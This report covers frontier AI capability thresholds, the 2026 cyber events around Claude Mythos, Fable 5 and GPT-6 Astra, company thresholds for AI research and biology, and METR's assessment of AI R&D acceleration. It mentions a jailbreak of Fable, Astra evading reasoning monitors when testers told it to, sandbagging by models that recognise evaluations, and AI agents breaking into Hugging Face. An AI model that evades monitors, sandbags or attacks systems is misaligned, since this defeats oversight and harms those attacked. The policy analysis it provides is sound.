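# Capability thresholds for automated AI research and dangerous biology

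## Capability thresholds and what happened when models crossed one in cybersecurity

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, the companies that build them have published policies on what they will do if one of their models becomes dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, compares twelve of these policies and finds that three dangers come up most often: AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that carries out or strengthens cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development by doing research at the level of a human expert.

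In 2026, AI models became capable enough in cybersecurity that companies and governments changed what they were doing. Developers and outside experts now watch for two other milestones. The first is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers, and each system may help build a better one. Six of the twelve policies in METR's comparison cover it by name. The second is AI as capable in dangerous biology as the strongest models of 2026 are in hacking and software. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons in some form. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, names this second milestone after Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skill alarmed governments in the spring of 2026.

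### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to it and protecting it from theft.

Most companies base their thresholds for cyber risk on a model's capabilities. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, compares this approach with three alternatives. Training compute is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always make a model more dangerous. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of mass harm, would target the right quantity, but nobody can estimate it reliably. A developer can also describe a harmful scenario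 and assess how far the model would advance it, which ties the threshold to real damage but only works if someone thought of the right scenario. Capabilities are a compromise because they track danger better than training compute does and are easier to measure than risk.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when its models were far below the capability thresholds in it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it wanted a guide for recognising progress and then planning what to do about it. Another reason to set thresholds early is that a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong interest in finding the model safe, and existing thresholds make that harder to do quietly.

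The procedure starts from a threat model, a plausible route by which a model could lead to catastrophe. The developer works out which ability would open that route, and that ability becomes the threshold. Testers then check whether a given model has it, usually during training, before release and again afterwards. They are supposed to draw out everything the model can do, because a model tested with poor tools or a small budget looks safer than it is. The company itself usually decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and it reports the tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. If the model has crossed it, the developer is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. These include protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who has them can run the model without restrictions. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer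 is supposed to stop. METR found that, as of December 2025, nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most company thresholds for cyber risk follow one of two patterns. The model either gives people with little expertise significant uplift, meaning they achieve much more with it than with other available tools, or can carry out a whole attack with no human involved.

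The forum concedes that companies have no agreed meaning for "significant", that developers have to use judgement, and that nobody has settled how much evidence is enough to say a model has crossed a threshold. When a model does cross one, the company must do certain things, and it may release the model once it judges that it has done them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

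The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them all. No model had done so before Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

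The network was easy to attack because it had no active defenders and lacked common protective software. The model was also not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI could conclude only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. The model failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment.

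In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a later state of the same model, which overcame that failure. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A model can apparently improve this much between tests without a new name or launch, so a system that ties its checks to releases could miss the improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts.

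Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 early partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

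It is hard to judge the model's ability from the 10,000 flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding a weakness from building something that exploits it. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. In curl, heavily audited open-source code that earlier AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The evidence for a real leap is much stronger for exploitation, where Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of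 the existing trend.

### The release, withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Claude Fable 5, which had the company's strongest safeguards to date, to the public. Both versions were unavailable to all users three days later.

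Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reconstructs how the government learned of it. Amazon first told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. On June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or take the models down.

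Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter followed that evening. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by 10pm.

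Many accounts say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) and Fortune both attribute that detail to a person close to the company, and Anthropic's public statement does not mention it. Accounts of the trigger also differ slightly. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, but Amazon's report concerned Fable.

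Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic called the jailbreak finding narrow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal at stake in the results, but it named the models, so outsiders with the Amazon report can check the claim fairly easily.

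On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Press accounts of how long the controls lasted range from two weeks to about three, but by Anthropic's dates it was 18 days. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming work.

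*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms from Lutnick's second letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI, meanwhile, had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

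### OpenAI's first model at the Critical level

OpenAI followed its set procedure more closely. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and kept later models at that level, through GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unfinished model called Astra, though it did not claim at that point that Astra had reached it. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training.

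OpenAI gave its firm verdict on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is at Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit-building. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those problems in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it compromised both.

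Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving other layers of protection to catch the rest. One of those layers is a set of monitors that read the model's reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade these monitors when testers told it to try.

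Part of the summer's delay had another cause. In July, agents running other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks because it wanted safer training environments before continuing. It is therefore difficult to say how much of its caution was due to the threshold and how much to the break-in.

### The December test

Outside evidence on OpenAI's second condition, carrying out a new attack on a well-protected target given a broad goal, came on December 1. AISI had spent five months building "Zero Energy", a harder simulation with proper security controls, this time without deliberately including a way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that both models took over the target in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model months earlier, failed every time.

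Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports a count of 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took five hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

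There are many reasons to be careful with this result. The models ran without their cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team watching it, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most real organisations rely heavily on cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

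AISI, however, called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, because the models had done original security research of a kind it had not seen in earlier tests. The set-up mistake makes that claim hard to fully accept for this network. The result also can't be used to rank the companies, since AISI had not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy.

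### Which warnings came first, and which decisions were improvised

People who measured these abilities had expected something like this. Until April 2025 no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises; a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI, a government body, also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, two months before Mythos, its internal estimate was 4.7 months. In March, Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing a model that the company itself considered a security risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

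The size of the step was harder to foresee. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos was seven months ahead of trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. AISI found that both models beat even its faster estimate, but it could not tell whether they marked a new trend. Seven months is a jump, though capabilities were already rising steeply. Defenders had less time to react because a competitor followed so quickly, with GPT-5.5 reaching a similar level in AISI's tests within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If that is right, one company's restraint gives defenders extra time only until the next company makes a comparably good general model.

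OpenAI at least had a text from before the event that defined Critical and required safeguards during development. Early access for defenders had less basis in existing policy. SecureBio calls it an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. It also ran into problems as it expanded. Washington approved a list of 111 further organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. On that account, the government was already moving towards action by the time of the jailbreak.

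The withdrawal of Fable was the most improvised of all. On June 2, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law instead, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the department's letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". In July a House committee asked a Commerce official, Kessler, how the decision was made. According to S&P Global, he would neither confirm nor deny a press report about Jassy's role.

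No shared standard existed for judging whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify pulling a model. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only afterward. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak Amazon found would have scored close to zero on the first criterion.

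## How AI companies define the thresholds for AI research and biology

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that sets thresholds for AI research and biology. The wording matters because the companies usually judge their own models. Their wordings differ, so one company could say that a model had crossed a threshold when another would not.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. An AI ability must offer a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

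OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It defines AI self-improvement as an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. In each area, a model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

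OpenAI wrote these definitions in April 2025. In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November, however, it was still rating its models as High or Critical.

Anthropic revises its document much more often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, was the fifth version that year. It describes each threshold in words and does not list tests for deciding whether a model has crossed it. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Its staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold.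 In the 2026 policy, Anthropic says it still cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. People with the same test results can therefore disagree about whether a description fits a model.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and defines each as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework has levels for misuse (including biological weapons), machine learning R&D, and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR included this version in its comparison of company policies.

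A company can define a threshold for AI research by comparing a model with a person in a particular job, asking whether AI could replace the whole research staff, or measuring how fast AI is improving. OpenAI and Anthropic combine these approaches.

### Comparing a model with a job

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Research engineers mostly build and run the software for experiments, while research scientists mostly decide which experiments are worth running. The comparison is with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. The fixed date keeps the standard from drifting, because researchers who already use AI every day might notice little difference when a slightly better model arrives.

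OpenAI's definition does not require a model to resemble an engineer. A model that is very good at finding bugs but bad at designing experiments could still have as much effect as an engineer. Someone has to estimate that effect, however, and the definition includes no formula for doing so.

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement gives early warning, because a model can be a very good assistant long before it can run a research programme. OpenAI says that reaching High suggests self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and that by then it needs to have made real progress on the safety and security work required at Critical. But reaching High is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving, because more engineers, however good, may not help much if a company's experiments are all held up by a shortage of chips.

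Anthropic also used to have an early threshold of this kind, called AI R&D-4, which covered AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It was the lower of the two levels Anthropic created when it split its AI research threshold in March 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company admitted that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like.

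Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4 has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones. Once a model crossed the old entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to explain the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Version 3.4 still calls for a similar argument when a company relies heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act alone and deceive. The trigger is now the chance that such systems could commit sabotage with lasting consequences, so Anthropic no longer has to decide whether a model is as good as a junior researcher.

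I think that is a better trigger for sabotage, but it leaves outsiders without a simple marker on the way to full automation.

### Replacing the research staff

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a single threshold for automated R&D. It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, because it expects AI systems to be strong in that field, finds them easier to assess there, and thinks faster AI research could very quickly lead to the dangers in every other field.

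Anthropic will say that a model has crossed the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It will also say so if AI progress speeds up enough, whether or not AI could replace everyone. The company only has to judge that the replacement would work, not try it, so in principle it could recognise the danger before reorganising its research around the model.

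OpenAI's Critical level includes a similar idea. OpenAI equates this level with recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each AI system builds a better successor. It calls "a superhuman research-scientist agent" a leading indicator that a model has reached this level, meaning that the agent should appear before the effects on progress do.

It is hard to know what would count as such an agent. AI systems already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should give readers a criterion for distinguishing that from a superhuman scientist. The objection seems right to me. Anthropic's threshold is easier to apply because it refers to a real group of people whose work and salaries the company knows.

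A threshold that requires full replacement can remain unmet for a long time while AI takes over most of the work. If AI did 90% of a project in almost no time and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project would go ten times faster, but the company would still need its staff. The limit on cost also excludes a system that costs ten times as much as human researchers, even though a company with plenty of money might use it for a few months on its most important project.

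### Measuring the pace of progress

Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. Anthropic's second way of crossing its threshold requires an acceleration of two, while OpenAI's second way of reaching Critical requires five.

In Anthropic's example of what it means by twice the rate, a company in a normal year triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold increase in scale (3 × 3). At twice the rate, the company would make two normal years of progress in one, so scale would have to increase 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

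Making two years of progress in one is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers could run twice as many experiments but speed up progress by much less, because the experiments compete for the same chips or because the easy discoveries have already been made. The February version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into a single year, which some readers could have taken to mean productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall improvement in AI capabilities.

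Progress must now be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The second baseline prevents a company from declaring a doubling just because it compared itself with a slow year.

Anthropic's threshold has two conditions besides speed. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

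In July Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate of progress doesn't change because something else is slowing it down. For example, a chip shortage might cut the yearly increase from ninefold to threefold at the company whose normal increase is ninefold. That would halve its rate of progress, because it would need two years to reach ninefold. If AI tools then doubled the rate, the company would be back at ninefold a year. The acceleration attributable to AI would be a factor of two, but the total acceleration would be a factor of one.

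Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, which is meant to identify the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It argues that if the two effects keep cancelling out, there is good reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate.

That makes sense if the worry is a runaway loop. But AI would still be doing much of the research in this case, and the shortage of chips might end. Anthropic also keeps adjusting the threshold, which is a little uncomfortable. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and reworked it three times in 2026. Both the April and the July changes ruled out the reading under which a model would cross the threshold sooner. Anthropic publishes each change with its reasons and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so outsiders can at least see what it has done. Whether Anthropic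 has already reached a doubling depends on how much AI speeds up its research in practice.

OpenAI measures progress in generations of models. A company meets its threshold when AI produces an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, two successive reasoning models, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. For Anthropic's imaginary company, five times the rate would mean five ninefold increases in a year, or a total increase of roughly 59,000 times. OpenAI does not measure progress in those units, so the figure only illustrates how much more progress its threshold requires.

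The higher pace has to last for several months. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator, and the lag would be long. If "several" means three, a company producing a generation every four weeks would meet the condition only after producing about three generations, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. Anthropic can act sooner because its definition covers expected as well as observed doublings, although an expected doubling is much easier to dispute.

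### One model, several verdicts

A hypothetical company took 20 weeks to produce each generation of models in 2024, its fastest pace before AI began helping with research. It now has a model that writes nearly all the code for its experiments, runs the experiments overnight and drafts the analysis. Human scientists still choose the questions and decide which results to believe. The company now produces a generation every eight weeks, mostly because of the model, and expects the next one to take even less time.

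OpenAI's definition of High compares the model with a job, and this model easily meets it because it gives each researcher at least the equivalent of a good engineer. The model cannot replace the research staff, because the company still needs its scientists. The company is moving 2.5 times as fast as before (20 divided by 8), which is enough for Anthropic's doubling but only half of what OpenAI requires for Critical.

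The model would therefore cross Anthropic's only threshold for AI research but be one level below OpenAI's highest. Someone comparing accurate reports from the two companies could easily conclude that they had built very different models.

If the company then loses half its chips and goes back to 20 weeks per generation, Anthropic's doubling disappears even though the model hasn't changed. A measure of pace depends on a company's chips and organisation as well as its model, so a rival with more computing power could get a dangerous acceleration from the same model.

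The reverse can happen with a better model. Suppose a successor could also choose the questions and judge the results, at three times the cost of the staff, but scarce chips kept each generation at 15 weeks. This model would cross Anthropic's threshold because it could replace everyone, even though progress was only a third faster than before. Anthropic is sensible to accept either kind of evidence, because it would miss one of these two models if it accepted only one kind.

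### Who gets help, and with what kind of weapon

Thresholds for biology mostly depend on how much training the user has and whether the weapon is already known. A novice has little or only basic relevant training. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives a university degree in science or engineering as an example. A known threat already exists, whereas someone would have to develop a novel one.

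The amount of training an attack requires affects how many people could attempt one. Far more people have a science degree than specialise in dangerous biology, and OpenAI expects a model at High to make attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent. A new agent could also make an attack more harmful. According to OpenAI, one that spread easily and killed a large share of those infected could cause millions of deaths, and society would have few defences ready.

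The companies' lower levels cover models that help novices create known threats. OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, biological or chemical weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The definitions differ slightly, so a model that helped a novice with production but not with any later step would fit OpenAI's wording but might not fit Anthropic's.

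The upper levels concern skilled people and novel threats. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new addition to the most serious class of biological agents on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list. A model also reaches Critical if somebody could connect it to laboratory equipment and it could then complete the whole process of creating a threat without human intervention, even if the threat is a known one that the law regulates.

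Anthropic bases its upper threshold, CB-2, on the view that a shortage of expertise is the main thing stopping people today from developing novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for the missing expert. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Without AI, the team would have to recruit a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps only hundreds. With the model, it could do the entire job, from design to use, without recruiting one.

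According to METR, Anthropic's upper threshold before the 2026 rewrite covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Greatly speeding up such a programme could be enough to meet it. Under the wording Anthropic adopted in May 2026, a model that made an expert team much faster would qualify only if it also removed the need for a rare specialist. However, the new threshold also covers private groups that have money but no state backing. Anthropic said it changed the wording to more closely fit the threat it was worried about.

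I find the new version clearer because biologists can sensibly argue about whether a model replaces a specialist. It is also demanding, since a model could help with nine parts of a project as well as the world's best specialist and still not qualify if the team needed that specialist for the tenth.

Neither company has a separate level for experts who use AI to work on known threats. OpenAI once had a similar level. METR notes that OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, "medium" because they could help experts plan how to produce known threats. Microsoft's policy still has a medium level for this, and Meta treats well-resourced, highly skilled groups that work with high-impact agents as a separate danger. Such people are the most able to act on good advice, so an improvement that looks small in tests could matter more when they use it, even though they arguably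 need AI the least.

Google DeepMind's wording depends much less on either distinction. A model reaches DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do, so a small rise in the chance of an enormous disaster could count for as much as a large rise in the chance of a smaller one. This is closer to what everyone wants to prevent, but it requires DeepMind to estimate probabilities that nobody knows well.

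All three companies also compare the model with a baseline. OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. DeepMind's baseline has no generative AI. These baselines are deliberately old because, if a company compared each model with the previous one, many small increases in capability could add up to a very large one without any single model crossing a threshold.

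A comparison with 2021 or 2023 shows how much AI has since changed what a novice can do, but not how much danger one company would add by releasing another model when similar ones are already available. A regulator deciding whether to block a release would want to know both.

### What the companies have declared

OpenAI's models had been approaching its High level in biology for some time. METR quotes OpenAI's assessment that deep research, an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, before accounting for safeguards. Anthropic already treats the protections for CB-1 as normal practice and promises to maintain or strengthen them.

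The clearest change in the AI research category came with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, 2026, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the card, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement and that Sol had not. It placed both at High in biology and chemistry.

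OpenAI also said that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it was releasing outside the company that had reached High in self-improvement. So GPT-6 Astra, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), had not reached High. An unreleased model may have reached it earlier.

| Company | Model | Date | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 10, 2026 | AI R&D-4: automating entry-level AI research | Not crossed |
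| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | High in AI self-improvement | Not reached (follows from OpenAI's November statement) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | High in AI self-improvement | Reached |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | High in AI self-improvement | Not reached |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | High in biology and chemistry | Reached |

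Under the April 2025 definition, the November verdict means that GPT-6.2 Astra helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a good mid-career engineer would. It does not mean that OpenAI makes progress at any particular speed, or that the model could work without the researchers. Critical would require a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold acceleration, either of which is well beyond a very good assistant.

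Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 is not directly comparable to OpenAI's, because Anthropic asked whether a model could do all of a junior researcher's work, while OpenAI asked how much its researchers gained from having the model. A model could be very useful to every researcher and still be unable to do a junior researcher's job, perhaps because it loses track of long projects.

In biology, OpenAI judged that neither model had reached its Critical threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also doubts that either model has reached it but says he is not confident. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that can tell a test from real use could, in principle, do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says that in such cases it should either find a test that overcomes the problem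 or assume that the model has the highest ability consistent with its results. Sandbagging could hide that a model had crossed a threshold, so it casts more doubt on a verdict of "not reached" than on one of "reached".

Outside testers could help, but they have been more involved in biology than in AI self-improvement. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, SecureBio and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, took part in the biology evaluations of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. AI self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. Part of the difficulty is that outsiders would need to see how OpenAI's researchers work, which is much more sensitive than giving a biologist access to a model. This need for inside knowledge also means that the people best placed to judge whether AI has become as useful as a mid-career engineer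 work for the company that has to act on the answer.

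## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026). METR, the non-profit that had compared the companies' safety policies, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI to do research.

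Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers have METR's conclusions but only part of the case for them.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 people and saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic also showed them records of its training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and algorithmic efficiency, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). But the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

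METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR still depends on Anthropic's goodwill, because the company can decide whether to allow another visit. But METR's researchers don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

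Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models defeat the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone could still make that argument from the public models alone. METR's public text refers to three recent unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

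### Comparing progress before and after October 2025

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The index uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. This puts the benchmarks on a common scale, so a model can get a score even if it took only some of them. hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public data have few links, so scores on Anthropic's index are not directly comparable to scores on Epoch AI's.

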